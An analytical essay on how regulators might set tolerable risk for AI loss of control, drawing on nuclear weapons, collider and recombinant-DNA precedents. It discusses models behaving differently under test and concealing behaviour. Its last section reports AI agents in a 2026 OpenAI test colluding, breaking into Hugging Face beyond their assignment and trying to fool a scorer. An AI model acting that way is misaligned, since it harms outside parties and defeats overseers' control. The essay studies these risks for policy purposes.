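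Volkswagen set a partial precedent when it sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and made the engine run cleaner until the test was over. But engineers had written that software for the purpose, and investigators could find it and question the people responsible. An AI model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

If that happened, it would also upset the way engineers calculate safety. They seldom establish a very low failure rate by waiting. They combine safeguards instead. Suppose that three independent safeguards each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance that all three fail in the same hour is

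0.001³ = 10⁻⁹

or one in a billion. But if whatever lets an AI system past the first safeguard also lets it past the other two, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000, a million times higher. Researchers who detected worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found signs that the model tried to conceal it, according to Collman and colleagues. Those cases show that concealment happens and that tests can catch it, but they give no idea of how often tests miss it.

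### The case against

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think most writers worry about losing control of AI without first saying what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people have been losing control for as long as they have had goals, and an AI system far below superintelligence can contribute without gaining control itself, by disrupting something people depend on, such as the food supply.

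This definition usefully corrects the picture of loss of control as a single moment when machines take over. Chin and colleagues point out that control exists at several levels, so an engineer might lose control of an agent while the company, or the government, keeps control of the situation. But the definition is too broad to provide a baseline for comparison. A farmer whose harvest fails and a government that cannot shut down a hostile AI system have both lost control in this sense, and a regulator cannot infer anything about the second from society's tolerance of the first.

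Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more practical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain in charge. They think an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone gives it power over something critical, and that operators can limit it with familiar methods such as monitoring, fail-safes and restricted access. If they are right, loss of control is a problem that ordinary safety engineering can address.

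Stix and colleagues at Apollo partly agree with this. They advise operators to give an AI system only the resources and permissions its task requires, a well-established principle in computer security. But they expect commercial and strategic pressure to push AI into critical work with ever wider permissions, and they argue that even a system with the right goals can malfunction. Their argument is theoretical, and they attach no probability to it. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that operators decide what a system can reach, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone having granted them access. A record of good behaviour in minor tasks is also less reassuring if a model can tell when it is being tested.

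The economist James Broughel objects to the reasoning that often follows once someone mentions extinction. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel warned policymakers about "Pascal's mugging", the argument that even the faintest possibility of human extinction justifies any expense to lower it. The arithmetic behind his worry is easy to reproduce. Suppose that a regulator values each life at $10 million. Then the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, and a safety measure that costs $1 billion pays for itself if it reduces the probability of extinction by

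$1 billion ÷ $80,000,000 billion ≈ 0.0000000125

or 1 in 80 million. Nobody can tell whether a given measure has an effect that small. A regulator who accepts this reasoning could justify almost anything, including two measures that contradict each other.

Broughel's remedy is to ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He thinks the strictest oversight can make sense for risks that are "fairly likely to occur and also devastating and irreversible". But most safety regulation addresses risks that are neither remote nor fairly likely. Nuclear accidents, for example, are not fairly likely, but they are likely enough that governments don't ignore them. Pascal's mugging is a good objection to arguments that rest on probabilities nobody could ever support with evidence, but the two sides disagree about whether the case for worrying about loss of control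 is one of those arguments.

Broughel also argues that resilience, by which he means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with harm, should be the default over prevention. He supports this with a table of eight scenarios, in which resilience is the better choice in four and prevention is never clearly better. This count proves little, because in those four scenarios either general AI is impossible or harmless, or no policy can achieve the desired result, so prevention could not have helped. The table leaves the choice open in the other four. He argues more convincingly that prevention carries its own risks, for instance if a pause stops careful developers and lets reckless ones catch up.

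### Borrowing a number from other industries

Loss of control has no tolerance of its own, so a regulator might try to borrow one from another industry. Koessler and colleagues, and Behrens and Özcan, collected figures from industries that regulators have supervised for decades. Each figure below is a probability, so 10⁻⁶ means one in a million.

| Industry | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour |
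| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ |
| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactivity | 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁴ a year, acceptable at 10⁻⁶ |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 10⁻⁹ a year, acceptable at 10⁻¹¹ |

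The aviation figure is a limit per hour, so the number of failures it permits grows with the total hours of operation, even though it looks like the strictest of the figures used for transport or power. At that rate, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would average one such failure a century. If a regulator applied the same limit to each hour that a copy of an AI model runs, a million copies running day and night would total 8.76 billion hours a year, and the limit would permit almost nine catastrophic failures every year. With a limit for each model or each developer, the total permitted would similarly depend on how many of them there are.

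The limits for 1,000 deaths avoid this problem because they are set per year, but they are inconsistent. The British and Swiss figures for acceptable risk differ by a factor of 100,000. Part of the difference may come from what the two rules cover, but it is still a reason not to treat any one limit as the risk society accepts.

Suppose that a regulator starts from the British figure of 10⁻⁶ anyway and extends it to the death of all 8 billion people. That is 8 million times as many deaths as 1,000. If the acceptable probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it becomes

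10⁻⁶ ÷ 8,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ a year

If it falls with the square of the number of deaths, it becomes

10⁻⁶ ÷ 8,000,000² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ a year

The first is roughly one extinction in 8 trillion years, nearly 600 times the age of the universe. The second is about 8 million times stricter. Starting from the Swiss figure would make both 100,000 times stricter.

The two rules differ in how much weight they give large disasters. Under the proportional rule, the expected number of deaths is the same at every scale, here one death in a thousand years, so a disaster that kills a million people counts as much as a thousand disasters that kill a thousand each. Under the squared rule, the single large disaster counts for more and must be a million times rarer than one of the small ones. Gillette and Krier's example of a city that dies all at once, along with every relationship in it, is an argument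 for something like the squared rule. The argument against it is that a regulator may spend heavily on one large danger and neglect smaller ones that kill more people in total.

The choice between the two rules depends on values, so no measurement can settle it. Neither rule counts the people who would never be born, and anyone who gives weight to future generations would want a stricter limit than either. The original limits were also set for industries whose benefits regulators knew. A country that sets a limit for lorries carrying chlorine, for example, has some idea of what it would lose without chlorine. The extrapolation applies the same trade-off between risk and benefit to a technology with different benefits, and to a harm that would leave nobody alive to enjoy them.

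Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators tried to correct for benefits. The regulators calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure, and applied that ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company that made it. The method has a worse problem with extinction, because the ratio only makes sense if someone survives to receive the benefits.

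### What developers and experts estimate

Developers do not report their models' risk on any of these scales. In the system cards published with new models in 2026, they rate the danger from misalignment with words such as "low" and "very low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, which is the usual explanation of how a strict loss of control might begin. METR's reviewers used the same terms when they agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

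Words like "very low" are hard to compare with a numerical limit. A 1 in 1,000 chance of death is very low for a patient facing a major operation, but the same probability is a thousand times the US limit for a large radioactive release. Collman and colleagues reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They contrast this with NASA, which often publishes both its estimated risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

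Companies can reasonably argue that an exact figure would suggest knowledge they do not have. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a strict numerical limit could tempt companies to produce whatever estimate passes it. But a developer could publish a wide range and explain it. Readers should know if "very low" covers everything from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion. If it means something narrower, the developer must already have a rough number in mind.

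Outside experts' estimates are far from very low. In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, carried out in late 2025, experts put the probability of a catastrophe from misalignment between 2025 and 2030 at about 17 percent if governments and companies continued as before, and at 9 percent with practical, cost-effective safeguards. If the risk is the same each year for five years, these estimates amount to about 3.7 and 1.9 percent a year. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to society that is harder to measure.

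There are good reasons to think these figures are too high, or at least that they do not measure extinction. A loss of $100 billion is a much lower bar than a million deaths, and an expert may have had only the money in mind. The experts also gave all 24 risks in the survey at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, even with safeguards, perhaps because people who assign probabilities to several levels of severity are reluctant to put almost nothing on the highest one. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Forecasting tournaments with a much higher bar, around 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. In one tournament, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent.

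A 3 percent risk over the rest of the century is about 4 in 10,000 a year. That is some 3 billion times the limit from the proportional rule, and 400 times the limit of 10⁻⁶ that British regulators ordinarily apply to an accident with 1,000 deaths. A regulator who believes the forecasters, even approximately, doesn't need to choose between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰, because the risk is too high under either rule and under much looser ones. A regulator who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor may think the probability too uncertain to state. People can neither agree that the risk is extremely small nor measure how small it is, and the choice of rule would decide the outcome only if they could do both.

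### Consistency without a comparator

The consistency objection in its original form depends on having something to compare the AI hazard with. Deviation can be compared with ordinary software faults, and a rule that penalized the deletion of a database by an AI agent but ignored the same deletion by a badly written script would be hard to defend. For bounded loss of control, the objection applies only to the familiar part of the harm. For strict loss of control, it fails because there is no comparable hazard.

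A weaker form of the objection survives. It holds that regulators should use the same method for new risks as for old ones, asking for evidence, counting the costs of a restriction, and giving no weight to unfamiliarity for its own sake. Broughel could accept this, but using the same method does not always favour developers. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet the standard. AI developers mostly do both themselves. Holding them to the older arrangement would treat them like companies in other dangerous industries, although Huber would reply that that arrangement is itself too hard on new products.

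The objection also applies to impossible standards. If a government refused to license a model until its developer had demonstrated a risk below 10⁻¹³ a year, it would be demanding proof that no industry has ever supplied. British safety law avoids the need for such a number by requiring operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule needs no baseline, but it does require comparing costs with benefits, and when the harm is extinction, reducing the risk by 1 in 80 million already justifies spending $1 billion. The rule is most useful for cheap, clearly effective measures, such as denying an AI system access that its task does not require. It gives little guidance on whether to delay a model for a year.

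Critics can also argue that it is inconsistent to reject a risk of extinction from AI when society already tolerates similar risks from other sources. An asteroid strike, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone, yet governments do not stop ordinary life because of these risks.

Natural risks give this charge some substance, because they can be estimated from the record of human survival. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If natural disasters had carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 5 percent, so the true rate is probably lower. Nobody chose that risk, and no regulator could have refused it, so it is a poor measure of what people accept. But suppose we use 1 in 100,000 as the baseline anyway. The US nuclear regulator's safety goals allow a power plant to add no more than 0.1 percent to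 comparable risks of death that people nearby already face. The same share of the baseline is 1 in 100 million a year. That limit is about 80,000 times looser than the one from the proportional rule, but the forecasters' estimate for AI is still 40,000 times higher, so AI would meet the limit only if the forecasters had overestimated the risk by at least that factor.

Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are closer comparisons because people create those risks, but governments have not accepted them the way they accept road accidents. They have banned biological weapons and signed treaties to limit nuclear ones, and the remaining danger exists partly because states cannot trust one another. A state that keeps its arsenal because its rivals have theirs has not decided that the risk is tolerable for everyone else. As with DNA suppliers, a government can also remove an inconsistency by doing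 more about the older danger.

The charge would be much stronger if AI reduced the other risks. If a model lowered the yearly chance of extinction from pandemics by 2 in a million but added 1 in a million through loss of control, refusing it would leave people in more danger, and Huber's argument about substitutes would apply to loss of control. To make that case, a developer would have to estimate both numbers, and current system cards describe the risk of loss of control only with a word.

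## Earlier hazards that had no precedent: the atomic bomb, particle colliders and recombinant DNA

Nobody has set an accepted level of risk for losing control of an AI system. But since the 1940s, scientists and officials have several times set limits on the risk from hazards that had never caused a disaster, some of which could in theory have spread across the whole world. In most cases, the people who wanted the work to go ahead also decided how safe it had to be.

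### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, during early work on the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release more heat and fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, went to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Their colleague Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and later said that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

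Theory supported Bethe, but he had little data. Physics Today points out that nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse before the first test in July 1945, so his estimates could not prove that ignition was impossible. Teller and two co-authors wrote a full report only in 1946, after the bombs had fallen on Japan. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the report's argument convincing, but notes that it mentions a "distant probability" that burning might spread in a more complicated way than it assumed, and that it recommends further work.

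The famous limit on this risk comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton would have called off the test if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

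Compton probably said something like what Buck reported, since Kent found no sign that he ever corrected her, as he had every reason to do if she had misquoted him. But the number itself is implausible. The 1946 report contains no probability, and Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced one. Bethe suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Bethe had already denied in print that any such probability existed, writing that ignition "is simply impossible". Sources also disagree on the figure. Nautilus and Kent give three in a million, but Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

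The episode is therefore poor evidence that anyone in 1945 applied a numerical limit, but it does show that a few physicists settled the question in wartime secrecy. The public could not object because hardly anyone outside the project knew of the danger before Buck's article, and the 1946 report stayed secret until the 1970s.

### One in a million for nuclear weapons

In 1955 the US Army tried to set an acceptable rate for accidental explosions of its own nuclear weapons by comparing them with existing hazards, much as the consistency objection recommends. Its analysts looked at the floods, earthquakes and tornadoes of the previous fifty years and proposed that accidental nuclear explosions could acceptably happen as often as natural disasters of similar size. Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, gives the resulting limits, which range from 1 in 100,000 a year for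 the largest hydrogen bombs to 1 in 20 a year for weapons below one kiloton.

The limits for all six sizes of weapon add up to about 0.06 explosions a year, so the Army's proposal would have accepted an accidental nuclear explosion about every 17 years, though usually a small one. The limits also do not fit their rationale very well. Hellman calculates that if the aim was to match the roughly 500 American deaths a year from natural disasters, the limit for the largest bombs implies 50 million deaths per explosion, about a third of the US population at the time.

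A 1957 military report raised a more basic objection. It argued that people see natural disasters as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would blame the military and the scientists for a nuclear accident. The public had never agreed to accept deaths from nuclear accidents, even if natural disasters killed as many people.

Accidents then made the question urgent. In January 1961 a B-52 carrying two bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, so only a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion (Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*). Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in January 1968 scattered plutonium.

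Under the standard that followed, the probability that faulty components cause a nuclear explosion before launch or arming must not exceed 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or 1 in a million in each accident, such as a crash or fire. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reproduces the standard from a letter of 14 March 1968 by Carl Walske, the Defense Department official who chaired the committee linking the military with the bomb makers. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) quotes the same figures.

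Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia, also explains how Walske and his advisers reached these numbers. The existing requirement was 1 in a million, but it did not specify whether that meant per weapon, per year or per accident. If it meant per weapon, a stockpile of about 10,000 weapons gave

10,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻²

or a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental explosion somewhere in the country, which Walske considered politically unacceptable. Sandia's engineers had meant 1 in a million per accident, so that figure stayed for accidents. For normal conditions the group chose a limit a thousand times stricter:

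10,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁵

They thought that 1 in 100,000 would probably be acceptable. They had no comparator for it, and nobody asked the public.

Walske also wrote in his letter that he understood the new standard would not make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. This suggests he thought existing designs were already close to it. Sandia's engineers soon found that they could not tell whether they were, because too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistics, and when components were tested in fire, circuit boards melted and made new electrical connections. *Nuclear weapon safety* summarises the findings of a later expert panel, which concluded that most weapons in the stockpile would need changes to meet the modern criteria.

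The engineers solved the problem by making safety depend on simple physical principles. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators. The arming signal is unlike anything a crash or a lightning strike would produce, and a part essential to detonation is designed to fail before the barriers do. To reach a failure rate of 1 in a million, designers can also put two independent devices in series, each with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Verifying the rate for each device with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, while verifying 1 in a million directly would take about 3 million.

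Multiplying probabilities can also hide a problem. In 1967 weapon designers learned that one bomb had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield if the explosive around its nuclear core went off at a particular point. They had understood the requirement to be 1 in a million. They argued that an accident had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off the explosive at that point, which brought the combined probability back to 1 in a million. Stevens thought this showed a basic weakness of the method, that it doesn't account for how errors in each estimate carry through to the total.

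Outsiders could not raise such doubts at the time because the discussions were secret. Insiders had some difficulty too. Sandia withdrew a critical report by one of its own engineers, Tom Brumleve, called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", although its managers later included him in a review of the subject. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* makes a different complaint, that upgrades to weapon safety save far fewer lives per dollar than other federal spending on safety. The group campaigns against new weapons facilities, so it has a reason to find the spending wasteful, but this is the sort of comparison that Huber wanted regulators to make.

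### Colliders and their reviewers

Particle colliders raised the problem of ignition again, this time in public. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). One fear was that a collision might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger, and a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, studied it separately.

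Both groups thought the disaster extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds. They also used evidence from the Moon, which cosmic rays have been striking for 4.5 billion years. Its survival limits how often such collisions could destroy it, which puts an upper bound on the risk from RHIC. Under the most cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven group's bound was at first about 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year life, which the group described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". CERN's main bound was 2 in 100 million.

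Kent multiplied these bounds by the world population of 6 billion. Even CERN's figure allowed

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The Brookhaven bound allowed 600,000, or 60,000 after the group refined its calculation. The leader of the CERN panel called the multiplication "absurd". But the panel had itself claimed that its bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at 2 in 100 million each, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63 percent.

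Kent then compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below 1 in a million. Scaling that limit in proportion to 6 billion deaths gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²². The same scaling gives similarly tiny limits for AI. Kent accepted that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit, but pointed out that a risk can be worth taking for its benefits without being negligible.

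These figures are upper bounds, so they do not show that RHIC was dangerous. If current theory is right, the true risk was zero. Kent objected that the reviewers had called the bounds reassuring in themselves, without any prior agreement on how much risk was acceptable.

Some of those involved tried to set a limit with an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from a large asteroid. Kent put that natural risk at about 1 in a billion a year. He found the test unconvincing, writing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that far more people die naturally.

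Kent's criticism led the Brookhaven reviewers to remove the reassuring language from their review and to say that they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. As he understood it, however, the government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the original version, and Brookhaven's website still carried that version in 2003.

Other critics objected to the choice of reviewers. The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2004 that the Brookhaven reviewers had strong motives to see the experiment go ahead. He proposed a federal board with the power to forbid research that put human survival at undue risk, as *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts.

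CERN faced similar complaints over its larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the LHC's safety case changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider could make a black hole in the foreseeable future. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make one under certain assumptions. A 2003 CERN report concluded that any such black hole would evaporate at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned this. In 2008 a study argued that some black holes would grow too slowly to matter and that observations of white dwarf stars ruled out the dangerous kinds.

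All five members of CERN's final safety group worked in its own theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion", meaning that cosmic rays had already shown the collider was safe, though he agreed that people had a right to see CERN demonstrate this. Johnson does not claim that the LHC is dangerous, and scientists normally replace weak arguments with better ones. But the conclusion that the collider was safe stayed the same each time the argument for it failed, so it is hard to know what evidence would have persuaded CERN not to run it.

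Independent reviewers were also scarce, since about half the world's particle physicists used CERN and most of the others knew physicists who did. Kent himself thanked CERN for financial support. Johnson therefore thinks courts should use qualitative reasoning to examine such disputes, including how the experts reached their answer.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified a problem that even an impartial reviewer would face. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion is giving the chance on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

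P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

which is a thousand times higher than the report's estimate. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would need retracting if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do. In 2007 an LHC magnet unit exploded during a test because of a design error. The head of the American laboratory that built it was "dumbfounded" that four engineering reviews had missed a simple balance of forces.

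The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. This chance may be small, since a bad proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge fall. If it is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total is only about 2 in a billion. The formula therefore shows that a tiny estimate deserves little trust, but it can't establish the true risk. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, so that a disaster requires several of them to be wrong at once. CERN improved its case in this way in 2008 by using both the slow-growth and white-dwarf arguments.

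This reasoning affects claims that AI is safe more than claims that it is dangerous. Suppose a developer puts the risk from a model at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the developer's argument is flawed and a 1 percent risk of disaster if it is. The total risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure. If a forecaster starts from 3 percent, the same allowance for error hardly changes the result. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point, that Pascal's mugging is no objection to worrying about AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". Those probabilities could also be wrong, but supporting a large estimate does not take the near-perfect argument that a one-in-a-billion estimate does.

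### Recombinant DNA

By 1974 biologists had learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses or new genes for antibiotic resistance might escape and spread. In July of that year a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments until they understood the risks better.

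The pause was voluntary, and researchers generally observed it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

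Neither Asilomar nor the NIH stated an acceptable probability of an epidemic. The closest equivalent was a test for some of the weakened bacteria, which required that no more than 1 cell in 100 million be able to pass on the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. Like Walske's limit per accident, this requirement specified how well a safeguard had to work. Scientists could check it in a laboratory, but they could not have checked a limit on the probability of an epidemic.

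Scientists made most of the decisions at Asilomar, and the organisers kept biological warfare and wider ethical questions largely off the agenda. But journalists attended, and the dispute soon reached the public. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of local non-specialists heard evidence from both sides. The board recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards, which the city made law in 1977. Ordinary residents had less influence over decisions about the bomb and the colliders.

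The rules then loosened as evidence accumulated. In one test, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, and the bacteria did not infect mice that ate them or were injected with them. The strict 1976 rules were temporary and allowed the experiments that showed they were no longer necessary, although in hindsight they may look like new-risk bias. Today's rules on pathogens, gene synthesis and gain-of-function research developed from a field that started with almost no record of accidents.

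### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems would struggle to recognise it and that the viruses that attack bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

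The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, thought that making one would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders not support the work, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Scientists discussed the danger again at Asilomar in 2025, fifty years after the 1975 meeting there on recombinant DNA, and further meetings followed in Europe.

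The proposal amounts to screening in Huber's sense, but his complaint about lost benefits applies less here because the known losses are small. Mirror molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists would let that research continue because making the molecules does not require a living mirror cell. The harder dispute is over how far to restrict intermediate steps. For example, a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins would make the drugs easier to produce, but it would also be a step toward creating a mirror cell.

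Outsiders can contest this warning far more easily than they could the decisions of 1945. The people who issued it published a technical report of about 300 pages and invited criticism, years before anyone could carry out the experiment. But their recommendation has no legal force of its own, and a privately funded laboratory could ignore it.

### How closely these hazards resemble loss of control

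These cases show that people have had to set tolerances without a record of disasters. They are less useful for setting limits on AI, because each resembles loss of control in only some respects.

| Hazard | Could it spread by itself? | Could people reverse it? | Evidence available beforehand | Could it work around safeguards on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere | Yes | No | Nuclear theory | No |
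| Accidental nuclear explosion | No | No, but the damage is limited | Weapon accidents, component tests | No |
| Collider disaster | Yes | No | Theory, cosmic rays, stars | No |
| Recombinant bacteria | Yes | Perhaps not | Experiments in containment | No |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Probably not | Biology of natural cells, mirror molecules | No |
| Strict loss of control | Perhaps, by copying itself | No | Tests that the model might recognise | Perhaps |

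Bomb makers and collider reviewers could base their safety arguments on known physics. In an essay that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* posted after his death, Bethe (2020) argued that nuclear reactions in the material around a bomb would be less frequent than those in stars, where the same laws apply. AI developers have no comparable theory to predict what a more capable model will do, and no natural record of similar events over billions of years. A safety argument for AI is therefore more likely to contain the kind of mistake that worried Ord and colleagues.

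Biology is closer to AI in this respect, since nobody can calculate from first principles how a new bacterium will behave in the wild. Bacteria can also evolve past a safeguard, though not intentionally. But a bacterium in a sealed laboratory does not adjust its behavior to pass a test, and no part of a nuclear weapon tries to imitate the arming signal. A capable model might do the equivalent of both, so a regulator could not safely multiply failure rates as Sandia's engineers did.

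The limits on safeguards still transfer better than the limits on catastrophe. A regulator could require a developer to measure and report how often its monitoring catches a model that other researchers have deliberately trained to evade it. This would resemble the test for weakened bacteria, but with more uncertainty, because a more capable model might find a method of evasion that the researchers had not thought of. Asilomar also suggests that people accept strict limits more readily when there is a way to relax them later. The biologists of 1974 could stop without losing much because they were few, they mostly depended on the same public funders, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed yet.

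## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: a familiar harm without a human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. The event closely resembles the imagined attack on the water company, since the damage was of a familiar kind but nobody had ordered it. It was a small case of loss of control over AI, so people setting limits on that danger have an accident to study, unlike those who set limits on the risk of igniting the atmosphere or destroying the Earth with a collider.

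### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use flaws in software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

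The agents were supposed to work separately in a closed environment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one part of the company's systems to administrator-level access in several. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had also reached five customer datasets, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

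Many of these agents had an impossible task, because the test included some flaws that nobody could exploit. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR's investigators read transcripts of the agents' reasoning and concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), had said that they went there for the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

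The transcripts also show that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. They joined because they expected it to help the group find a way to cheat, and because they tended to help one another. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon took part.

METR's account has gaps. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The investigators did not assess how serious the breach was or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. They could not run the main model themselves, and because the transcripts were so long, most were read by AI agents that the investigators called "often-unreliable". One commenter on *Brief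 independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that their American counterparts get after a plane crash. That demand is fair, since an airline does not choose the dates that crash investigators may examine.

### Control and the four tests

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. The staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but security managers did not yet realise how much the agents were communicating.

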